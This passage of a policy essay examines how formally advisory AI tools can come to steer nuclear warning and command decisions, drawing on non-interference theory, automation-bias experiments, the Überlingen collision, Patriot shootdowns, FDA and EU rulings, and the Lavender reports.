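Even with that limit, verification would take substantial resources. Newell's *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software* describes ISPAN as 17 applications from five contractors that have to work together, and explains that they can't be fully tested without real data on protected systems. An independent verifier would need access to some of the government's most secret information, including the targets. Verifying a small checking program would require fewer people with that access, which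 is another reason to certify the check and leave the larger planning tool outside the critical class.

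## Measuring how advice influences a formally separate decision

An operator who loads a coordinate from a planning program leaves a file that a reviewer can trace, but a commander who reads a model's assessment of an attack and then makes his own decision may leave no such trace, even if the assessment changed that decision. This influence is an example of informational coupling, in which people or data carry the influence of one system into another without any control connection. Computer scientists have an exact definition of separation that helps locate the coupling, and psychologists have measured how readily people follow automated advice. No public study seems to have measured this in officers in a nuclear command post.

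### Non-interference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982 to protect secrets by guaranteeing that nothing a user with secret access did could change what an uncleared user saw. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines it in terms of security domains. One domain does not interfere with another if none of the first domain's actions can influence the outputs the second later receives.

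The same definition works for keeping AI out of a nuclear function. Let a be everything that goes into the AI model, r everything else that reaches the protected function, and D what the function does. The model does not interfere with the function if

D(a, r) = D(a′, r) for every a, a′ and r

If everything else stays the same, an engineer can change the model's inputs in any way without changing how the function behaves.

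In one example, a circuit alerts bomber crews when, and only when, a commander presses a switch, whose position is r. A learned model runs on another computer with no cable to the circuit. Whatever data the model receives, the circuit's output depends only on r, so the model does not interfere with the circuit.

If we widen the boundary to include the commander, r becomes the radar data and reports he receives, and the model's assessment, a, appears on his screen. If there is even one situation in which he would press the switch after reading "attack" but not after reading "no attack", D depends on a and the condition fails, even though the wiring has not changed.

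A contractor can correctly claim that the model is separate from the alert circuit while a critic correctly says that it influences alerts, because the contractor is using the narrow boundary and the critic the wide one. No useful advisory model can meet the condition at the wide boundary, since there is no reason to install a model whose advice never changes a decision. A developer who claims that a tool improves commanders' decisions therefore cannot also claim that it has no influence on those decisions.

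A later version of the theory, intransitive non-interference, permits influence that passes through a named intermediary. An encryption device is one such intermediary, since it lets secret data reach an open network only in scrambled form. Most promises to keep a human in the loop amount to naming an officer as the intermediary. But meeting this condition shows only that all the influence goes through the officer. Someone still has to show that the officer does more than pass the advice on, just as engineers have to show that the encryption device scrambles the data.

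### Putting a number on influence

People don't always make the same decision twice, so one changed decision proves little. A better measure compares probabilities while the other evidence stays fixed:

influence = P(alert | model reports attack, r) − P(alert | model reports no attack, r)

Suppose 300 officers see the same ambiguous radar data. A hundred also see a model's report of an attack, a hundred see its report of no attack, and a hundred see no report. If 30, 10 and 12 officers in these groups, respectively, alert the bombers, the influence is 20 percentage points, the difference between the first two groups. Compared with the group that saw no report, the report of an attack added 18 alerts and the report of no attack removed two.

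To detect a difference between 10 and 20 per cent, a trial like this needs about 200 people in each group, assuming the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. Few nuclear command posts could supply that many. Giving each officer several cases helps, but less than adding officers, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

When the model is right and the officer would have been wrong, a large influence is the benefit the tool was meant to provide. Saltini warns that too much or too little trust can skew decisions even when the AI has not failed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of too little trust. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,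 but the crew rejected the output. Experimenters therefore need to measure the influence of correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Routes that need no recommendation

A model can change a decision without recommending anything, by controlling which information a person sees, when and in what form.

| Route | Example in a warning centre | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | From 40 reports on a submarine fleet, the model shows the five about departures and leaves out the notice of a routine exercise | Every report on the screen is true |
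| Ranking | The model lists "attack" first among four explanations of a radar track | The four explanations |
| Framing | The screen reads "70 per cent likely to be an attack" and not "30 per cent likely to be harmless" | The probability |
| Timing | The model's assessment appears several minutes before the radar data | The data that eventually arrives |
| Default option | The menu opens with "raise alert" already selected | The choices on offer |

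An experimenter can measure each route in the same way by changing only the display feature involved and comparing the decisions. Filtering is the hardest route for an officer to notice, because a missing report leaves no gap on the screen. It may also become more common, as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes uses of AI that move sensing, targeting and elements of judgement deeper into the system.

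The Air Force's human-intent rule would not normally cover a preselected option in a warning centre, because the menu does not produce a Critical Signal. Habits can also act as defaults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot air defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems failed. Established practice had favoured the automated settings, which made it easier for a system error to lead to a launch.

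When an officer consults a language model, the wording of the question affects the model's answer, and the wording of the answer affects the officer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also cites an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. In CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, every language model was more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. An officer who sees only one answer to one question cannot detect these effects.

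These are tests of models, not of the people who read them, but the two effects combine. Suppose that rewording a question reverses the model's advice in 20 per cent of cases, and that reversing the advice changes 25 per cent of officers' decisions. The choice of wording then changes about

0.20 × 0.25 = 5 per cent

of decisions, although it has nothing to do with the enemy. Both percentages are invented for the example. A reviewer could measure the first cheaply by running the model many times, and would need officers only for the second.

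### Two indications from one model

Some coupling would mislead even an officer who weighed the evidence perfectly. Suppose he starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that an attack is under way. A satellite display then indicates an attack, and so does an intelligence summary. Each indication is 100 times as likely to appear during an attack as at other times. If the two are independent, he can multiply:

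1/10,000 × 100 × 100 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50 per cent. But suppose one model upstream produced both indications, by classifying the satellite data and passing its classification to the program that wrote the summary. The summary then adds no evidence, and the correct calculation is

1/10,000 × 100 = 1/100

Odds of 1 to 100 are a probability of about 1 per cent, so the officer has overestimated the danger by a factor of about fifty, even though he has no tendency to defer to machines. His only mistake is about where the summary came from, and he may have no way to discover that mistake from his screen.

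Two sources often share only some of their errors. Suppose each source always reports a real attack and falsely reports one in 1 per cent of quiet periods. The table shows the probability of an attack when both sources report one, depending on how often the second source repeats the first source's false reports.

| Chance that the second source repeats a false report | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
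| 1 per cent (independent sources) | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 100 per cent (one source in effect) | 1 per cent |

A modest overlap in the sources' false reports therefore causes most of the officer's overestimate. At 10 per cent, the second source still catches nine out of ten of the first source's false reports, but an officer who assumes the two are independent believes an attack is more than five times as likely as it is. Such an overlap can undermine dual phenomenology, and can also arise between programs from different contractors if both adapted the same language model.

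Dependence can also pass through people. For example, an analyst who finds the model's output convincing may tell the commander that she expects an attack, and he may count her opinion as separate from the display. In a conference, several officers who have read the same merged picture can appear to have reached the same view independently. To find such overlaps, a reviewer has to trace each indication, including spoken ones, back to its origin and note every model, dataset and person it shares with another.

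### Experiments with students and pilots

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output when other available evidence contradicts it (an error of commission) or to miss an event the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment. The details here come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges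 were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the instruments in front of them contradicted those instructions.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average they thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. An officer's assurance that he doesn't fully trust a model is therefore weak evidence about what he will do.

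The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid missed, but across all 100 events, the NASA report shows that students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84. The aid itself was right on 88, so students using it did hardly better than the aid alone. For an airline, five more correct responses in 100 might justify a new kind of mistake. But the average is a poor guide for a warning centre, where nearly all events are harmless and one wrong response could outweigh thousands of right ones.

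Professional pilots have made the same errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In another experiment, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25 per cent of those with paper checklists. The article gives no sample size for either experiment, so the percentages may be imprecise.

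### Experiments with the public and cadets

In the largest military experiment, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in ten partly hidden images were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each image. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

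Participants who received a recommendation changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice and other factors held constant, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. These figures measure influence rather than bias, because they count changes towards both right and wrong answers. They are an imperfect measure of influence because people who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers, so nobody knows how many participants would have changed their answers without advice.

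In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group did so 18.2 per cent of the time, after statistical adjustment.

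Those percentages seem to include people whose first answer was wrong and so already agreed with the advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent of the images right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. If those proportions held in the test, then among people who first answered correctly and were given wrong advice, roughly 11 per cent of the cadets and 35 per cent of the public switched to the wrong answer.

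Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. Skill could also explain it, because someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to an adviser. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill only roughly. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time.

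Algorithms did not consistently influence people more than human analysts did. Neither the cadets nor the comparison group changed their answers significantly more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst. Among all 9,000 adults, the human analyst had more influence when both were described as well tested, and the algorithm had more only when both were described as still in testing. Reviewers should therefore examine an analyst who passes on a model's conclusion as closely as the screen that displays it.

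Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials. Only about half the trials offered correct advice, so this would mean that participants rejected nearly all of it. The figure probably includes trials in which people kept a first answer that already agreed with the advice, so it shouldn't count as evidence of widespread distrust.

### How far the results apply to warning officers

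Warning officers train for their task, work in teams and know how serious a mistake could be. The cadet results give some reason to expect warning officers to do better than the public. The results for pilots are a reason not to expect too much, since the pilots were also trained professionals who knew the correct procedure and could state it afterwards.

The laboratory rates could also be too low, because about half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, whereas a warning officer might work with a model for years without seeing it make a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. A 12-minute experiment also cannot measure how officers' habits change over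 years of use.

The tasks also differ. A participant can find the right answer by looking closely at an easy aircraft image, but an officer with an ambiguous radar track may have no way to resolve it before a decision is due. The experiments are good evidence that people can follow wrong advice that plainly contradicts what they see, and that the effect can be large. They don't provide a percentage that a reviewer could use in a safety calculation for a command post.

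### Warnings, training and a second person

Skitka tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same simulator. Some learned that they must check every instruction from the aid, and others learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

Neither the prompt nor the second person had any effect. Training students about the bias worked best, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (more than 40 per cent), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after training that told them they must verify the instructions. Training about the bias did not reduce omissions.

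The result for pairs matters because nuclear procedures rely heavily on having two people. The experiment tested whether two people notice a machine's mistake, while two-person control of a weapon guards against one person acting without authority, so the result doesn't show that two-person control fails. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Still, both students watched the same screen with the same aid, and designers should avoid that arrangement. A second officer is more likely to help if he works from the separate sensor data and doesn't see the model's output until he has reported his own view.

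### Access to raw data

Officers need the raw data to check a model's conclusion, but having it is not enough. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen, and the pilots had five other fire indicators. A person may fail to look at the other evidence, discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Putting the raw data on the screen helps only with the first of these failures.

A designer could go further and require the officer to enter something from the raw data, such as the number of radar tracks, before the system accepts his assessment. That would at least show that he had looked at the data, which the word "Verify" does not. None of these experiments tested such a requirement, and people under pressure might learn to copy the number without thinking.

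Explanations from the model are a doubtful substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Herbert Lin's more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is that machine learning finds correlations, so on its own it can provide a statistical reason for a conclusion but never a causal one. An explanation might show that a track resembles past missile launches without identifying what caused the resemblance.

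### Judgement before advice

Another design has the officer record an assessment before the model's output appears. He can then compare the advice with his own view, and the system records every case in which the advice changed his mind. Over time, those records would let a reviewer estimate the advice's influence from ordinary work, without recruiting hundreds of officers for a trial.

The aircraft experiments can't show whether this design works, although they are sometimes taken as support for it. Every participant answered before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. The experiments do show that answering first does not remove the advice's influence, since some people abandoned correct answers after seeing it.

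The design also takes time, which may be the scarcest resource in a warning centre. Two officers could work in parallel, one with the model and one without it, and compare their conclusions. But if the model had already filtered the reports or merged the radar tracks, both officers would be relying on its output, and their conclusions would not be independent.

### Labelled sources and stated uncertainty

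The most direct remedy for hidden dependence on a shared model is to label each indication with its source. A display could then group all indications from the same model and count them as one. The officer with the satellite display and the intelligence summary would see one indication of an attack, and his estimate would stay near 1 per cent. The group has to include every indication from that model, because an officer who trusts the grouping will treat anything outside it as independent.

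The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was labelled as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting such labels is sensible if the people who write them are reliable, and it gives a programme office considerable influence over how much officers defer to its software.

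A stated probability can mislead even when the model calculated it correctly. Suppose a model reports that a track is 97 per cent likely to be an attack. Its developers trained it on a collection in which half the examples were attacks, because it would have learned little from data that contained almost none. Within that collection, its percentages are accurate. A report of 97 per cent means odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, starting from even odds. In real life the officer starts from 1 to 10,000, so the odds after the report are

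1/10,000 × 32 = 32/10,000

The probability of an attack is therefore about 0.3 per cent, so an officer who reads the figure on the screen as that probability will be wrong by a factor of about 300. The display could instead report how much the evidence should multiply the odds, or show the result for a realistic starting probability. Both require someone to choose a starting probability, which is a judgement about the political situation that the model's developers are badly placed to make. No one can check such figures against experience.

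A model can also express uncertainty by giving no advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on whether this changes how people treat the advice they do receive. Participants make eight decisions. For the first six, one group has an AI that sometimes abstains and the other has an AI that always advises. Both groups then receive identical advice on the last two, so any difference in acceptance must come from their earlier experience. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend addressing training, design and organisational processes together, and abstention would need all three. Officers who had learned that the model gives advice when it is confident might take its abstention during a real attack as a sign that nothing was wrong.

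## Keeping an advisory system advisory

Laboratory experiments on automated advice are too short to show how a tool's role changes over years of use. A system can remain formally advisory, with no connection to any switch, while staff, procedures and other software come to depend on it so heavily that nobody can realistically refuse its advice. This problem has a longer record in aviation, air defence, medicine and consumer credit than in nuclear command, and officials in each of those fields have had to work out when a system was no longer merely advisory.

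### Collision avoidance in aircraft

An airliner's Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each comes closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers assumed crews would respond within five seconds without asking air traffic control.

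From the 1960s to the 1980s, planners described such systems as a backup to air traffic control, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But in 1992, the American airline pilots' union told Congress that it wanted an emergency system to which pilots would respond "in a mandatory sense". Nobody had settled which description applied when the system and a controller disagreed.

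On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller and the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave a Russian Tupolev airliner opposite instructions over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller, in Zurich, was handling all the traffic alone from two screens ten feet apart, and maintenance had shut down his visual conflict alert and the main telephone line. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and a Boeing cargo aircraft to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that "it says 'climb'", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

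Each crew had followed its training. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual required pilots to follow TCAS advisories. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup but elsewhere emphasised following it over a controller's instructions. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan the year before.

German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give the advisories priority. ICAO did so in November 2003, according to the company blog post *Überlingen* by MiGFlug. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the system's design allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. Pilots may still refuse if the manoeuvre would be dangerous. Airbus later introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre unless the crew disconnects it. European regulators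 first certified it in 2009, for the A380.

The system went from backup to near-command to automatic execution, though its instructions are still called "advisories". Regulators had a sound reason for the change, since coordinated manoeuvres protect both aircraft only if both crews comply. The danger at Überlingen came from leaving it unclear whether crews had to follow the advice. A nuclear command post that installs a warning model should decide beforehand what happens when an officer disagrees with the model's output, because there will be no time to settle this during an alarm.

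### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air defence missile system's software could control much of an engagement, so the system was never purely advisory, but the US Army relied on operators to supervise it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. They also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three people, after the system misidentified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

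The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received so little information from other radars and aircraft that a crew could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

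That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time for thought. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles. Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, so an operator could watch the system for weeks without seeing it make a serious mistake. But by the board's account, two of the eleven targets at which Patriots fired were friendly aircraft. The operators' everyday experience of the software was therefore a poor guide to how far they should trust it when firing.

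Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an Army Research Laboratory team blamed "undisciplined automation" of Patriot's control functions for problems with operators' awareness. The team recommended more effective operator control and reassessing how much expertise the job required.

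The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused the incidents. Excessive trust was probably only part of the problem, because even a sceptical operator in an isolated battery with an unreliable identification system would have had little evidence to challenge the software.

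### Whether a doctor can check the advice

American medical regulators try to identify excessive dependence before a product reaches its users. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors and other health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

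The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it still listed as final in September. Under this guidance, the developer should identify the data the software uses and describe in plain language how the algorithm was built and validated. The output should also show the doctor what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

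Software for urgent decisions fails the test because a doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical records, but would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours. The boundary is still vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA moved the limit on urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical".

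A developer whose product fails the test loses the exemption and must meet the rules for medical devices, but the product is not banned. Nuclear rules could work the same way. A model that assesses a possible attack minutes before a decision would fail, so it would need stricter verification even though a person makes the decision. A model that recommends replacing a radar part next week could pass.

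The test has a weakness that nuclear reviewers should not copy. It concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer can satisfy it by supplying explanations that doctors never read. FDA suggests usability tests only "in some cases". It also says it will not enforce its device rules against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But deciding that only one option is appropriate is a large part of the decision. If nuclear reviewers were as lenient, a planning tool could show a president one strike option and still count as advisory.

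### When a credit score becomes a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how recipients use advice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). OQ, a German woman, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but not which details it used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

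European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

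The judges were also concerned about a gap in responsibility. If the score were only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because the bank made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same could happen in a command post, where the programme office says the officer decides and the officer says only the developers understand the model.

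After the ruling, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. The ruling does not apply to nuclear weapons, but its test is useful because it depends on behaviour rather than a product's label. A reviewer could apply the test by measuring how much the model influences officers' alerts.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how the banks behaved. Someone has to establish that behaviour, and agreement between scores and lending decisions is ambiguous evidence on its own, because banks might follow a score closely for the good reason that it predicts defaults well. Nuclear reviewers would have even less evidence, since banks make thousands of lending decisions, while evidence about responses to a reported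 attack would come mostly from exercises.

### Target lists in Gaza

The most detailed public account of recent AI-assisted targeting concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. They also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. According to the officers, one of them might spend only 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and one described his role as a "rubber stamp".

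The Israeli military disputes this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that a system called Lavender exists, but they don't agree on its function, its error rate or the quality of the human review.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could approve 180 names in an hour, including about 18 mistaken ones. Checking that each target was male would catch very few of those mistakes, because a civilian man wrongly listed as a militant would pass. If the military's account is right, the analysts' separate examination could catch many more. Both accounts include a human decision in the formal procedure, so an outsider would need records of the analysts' examination to judge between them.

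### Causes of the drift

Time pressure is the most obvious cause. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision, too little time to work out whether the controller or the computer was right. People in that position need a rule about which source to follow, and once they have one, they stop weighing the advice.

Heavy workload has a similar effect even when no single case is urgent. An officer with 200 reports to assess in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, so accepting the model's answer may be the only way to finish. The problem gets worse if managers set quotas by how many reports officers can process with the model's help.

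Blame can also make deferring the safer choice for an officer who does not believe the model. Suppose he thinks there is a probability p that its advice is wrong. If he overrides good advice he faces a penalty A, and if he follows bad advice he faces a penalty B. He protects himself by overriding only when

p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + B)

Suppose an operator's penalty for wrongly overriding the system's advice is five times as large as the penalty for wrongly following it. To minimise his expected penalty, he should follow the advice unless he is more than 83 per cent sure that it is wrong. These penalties are invented, but an organisation that investigates every override and never investigates agreement would create the same incentive. Commanders could reduce that incentive by reviewing samples of both overrides and agreements.

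Staff cuts remove the people who could do the work without the tool. At Zurich, management had accepted that one controller would work at night while the other rested, which depended on quiet traffic and working equipment. Labour-saving tools give managers a reason to make similar cuts, though no new tool caused the one at Zurich. If a warning centre replaces six analysts with a model and two analysts, the remaining two may be allowed to reject the model's output but unable to produce their own.

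Closer integration can change an advisory tool's role without anyone deciding that it should. A warning model might at first send its assessment only to an officer's screen. Engineers might then let planning software read the assessment too, so that it can start preparing options early. By the time the officer rejects the assessment, commanders may already have those options. Each connection could pass its own technical review, yet together they let the assessment have effects whether or not the officer agrees with it.

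### When following the advice is right

The Überlingen collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS, so increasing reliance on a tool is not always a mistake. If people override good advice without being able to recognise the bad, they make matters worse. Suppose a model is right on 99 per cent of yes/no questions and an officer reverses 5 per cent of its answers at random. The share of correct answers falls to

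0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 94.1 per cent

An officer's overrides help on this measure only if more than half of the answers he reverses are wrong. A rule that forced officers to disagree with a fixed share of the advice would therefore be a bad safeguard.

Accuracy is a poor measure for nuclear warning, however, because the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. A pilot who follows an unnecessary TCAS advisory typically changes altitude by 300 to 500 feet, according to aircraft documents cited by the FAA, and can then return to the assigned altitude, but a president who launches missiles on a false warning cannot recall them. Real attacks are also so rare that nearly every report of one would be false, even from a very accurate system, so a rule of always following such reports would be indefensible.

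Relying on a model is easier to justify in predictive maintenance, where mistakes are usually minor, reversible and common enough for people to learn from, provided crews still inspect parts the model has not flagged.

### Signs to monitor

A programme office can look for drift while a tool is in use, but every practical sign is open to more than one interpretation.

| Sign | What may indicate drift | Weakness |
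|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Officers reject less of the advice each year | The model may have improved |
| Decision time | Officers accept serious assessments within seconds | Experts also work quickly, and people who know about the timing can simply wait before answering |
| Work without the tool | Officers become slower or less accurate when supervisors switch it off | Crews can rehearse for a scheduled drill, and a quiet day does not resemble a crisis |
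| Response to planted errors | Officers accept advice that supervisors have made wrong on purpose | Officers may learn to recognise the tests, or mistake a real event for one |
| Staffing and connections | Managers cut posts, or other programs start to use the output | The changes may have other causes and do not show how officers decide |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are wrong, and each crew overrides 50. The first crew rejects 45 wrong answers and five right ones, while the second rejects three wrong answers and 47 right ones. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but only the first is an effective check. Supervisors can tell the crews apart once they know which advice was wrong. In a warning centre they often find out, because if a reported attack never arrives, the report was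 false.

Planted errors test officers more directly, but a small test can't rule out a substantial miss rate. Officers who catch all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such errors in general, at 95 per cent confidence. Supervisors must also run these tests on separate equipment, because simulated attack data in the live computers caused the 1979 false alarm.

How well officers can work without the tool is probably the most useful sign of whether it is still advisory, because they need an alternative when they distrust its advice. A centre should set a minimum level of performance without the tool before it enters service. If crews later fall below that level, the office should restore the missing skills or staff, or stop treating the tool as advisory and verify it to the stricter standard.

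### The dispute over nuclear command

American commanders who want more AI in nuclear command mostly cite speed. At the 2025 symposium that TWZ covered, Maj. Gen. Neuman said that without considering AI "we're going to lose", and that the next command system would have to exploit how fast computers process data. Gen. Cotton had said in 2024 that Strategic Command would never have a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the missiles. He wanted AI to speed up work on intelligence reports and the status of his own forces. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, an Air Force deputy chief of staff, promised that the president would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

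These assurances rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but none of them addresses the possibility that an advisory system will gradually come to determine the decision. A president could keep the final decision under every arrangement the generals describe and still have no practical way to question the assessment behind it. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force came closer to addressing this problem at the same event, when she called for testing, validation and oversight to reduce the risks.

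In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed going beyond an advisory system. They argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an automated system that would detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance, because faster enemy missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. That difficulty is real, but a false warning would cause such a system to attack, with no one like Petrov to doubt the warning.

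Herbert Lin wants firmer limits, though he does not oppose every use of AI in the nuclear enterprise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* he argues that keeping a human "in the loop" is too weak a commitment, and prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which at least direct attention to what the person does. He also thinks that decisions about nuclear weapons need wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably not the right ones to make them. An officer who only confirms a model's output contributes none of those qualities. But there is no agreed test for "meaningful", so an organisation could adopt the word while its officers' role continued to shrink.

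Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, the former officials who spoke to ChinaTalk, disagree with both extremes. McGuire welcomes AI in early warning but not in the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he would accept a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. After the first use of a nuclear weapon, however, he expects people to delegate many decisions, potentially including further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president approving one overall option, which autonomous systems already near their targets would then carry out without separate approval for each strike. He says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but that the question might arise in 30 years.

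Vaddi also sees a possible benefit for arms control. If autonomous conventional weapons could find and destroy mobile missile launchers, the United States would not have to reserve nuclear weapons for those targets and might eventually need a smaller nuclear arsenal. But the autonomous weapons could also make an adversary fear for its nuclear forces and put them on higher alert, so shrinking the U.S. arsenal this way would not necessarily reduce the risk of war.

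McGuire's line also depends on knowing whether nuclear war has begun. If a learned system wrongly reported a nuclear explosion, commanders might believe that first use had happened and start delegating decisions that the rule had reserved for people. Under a rule that relaxes after first use, people would therefore need to confirm the explosion from evidence that does not pass through the same system.

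## Reviewing a claim that AI is separated from critical functions

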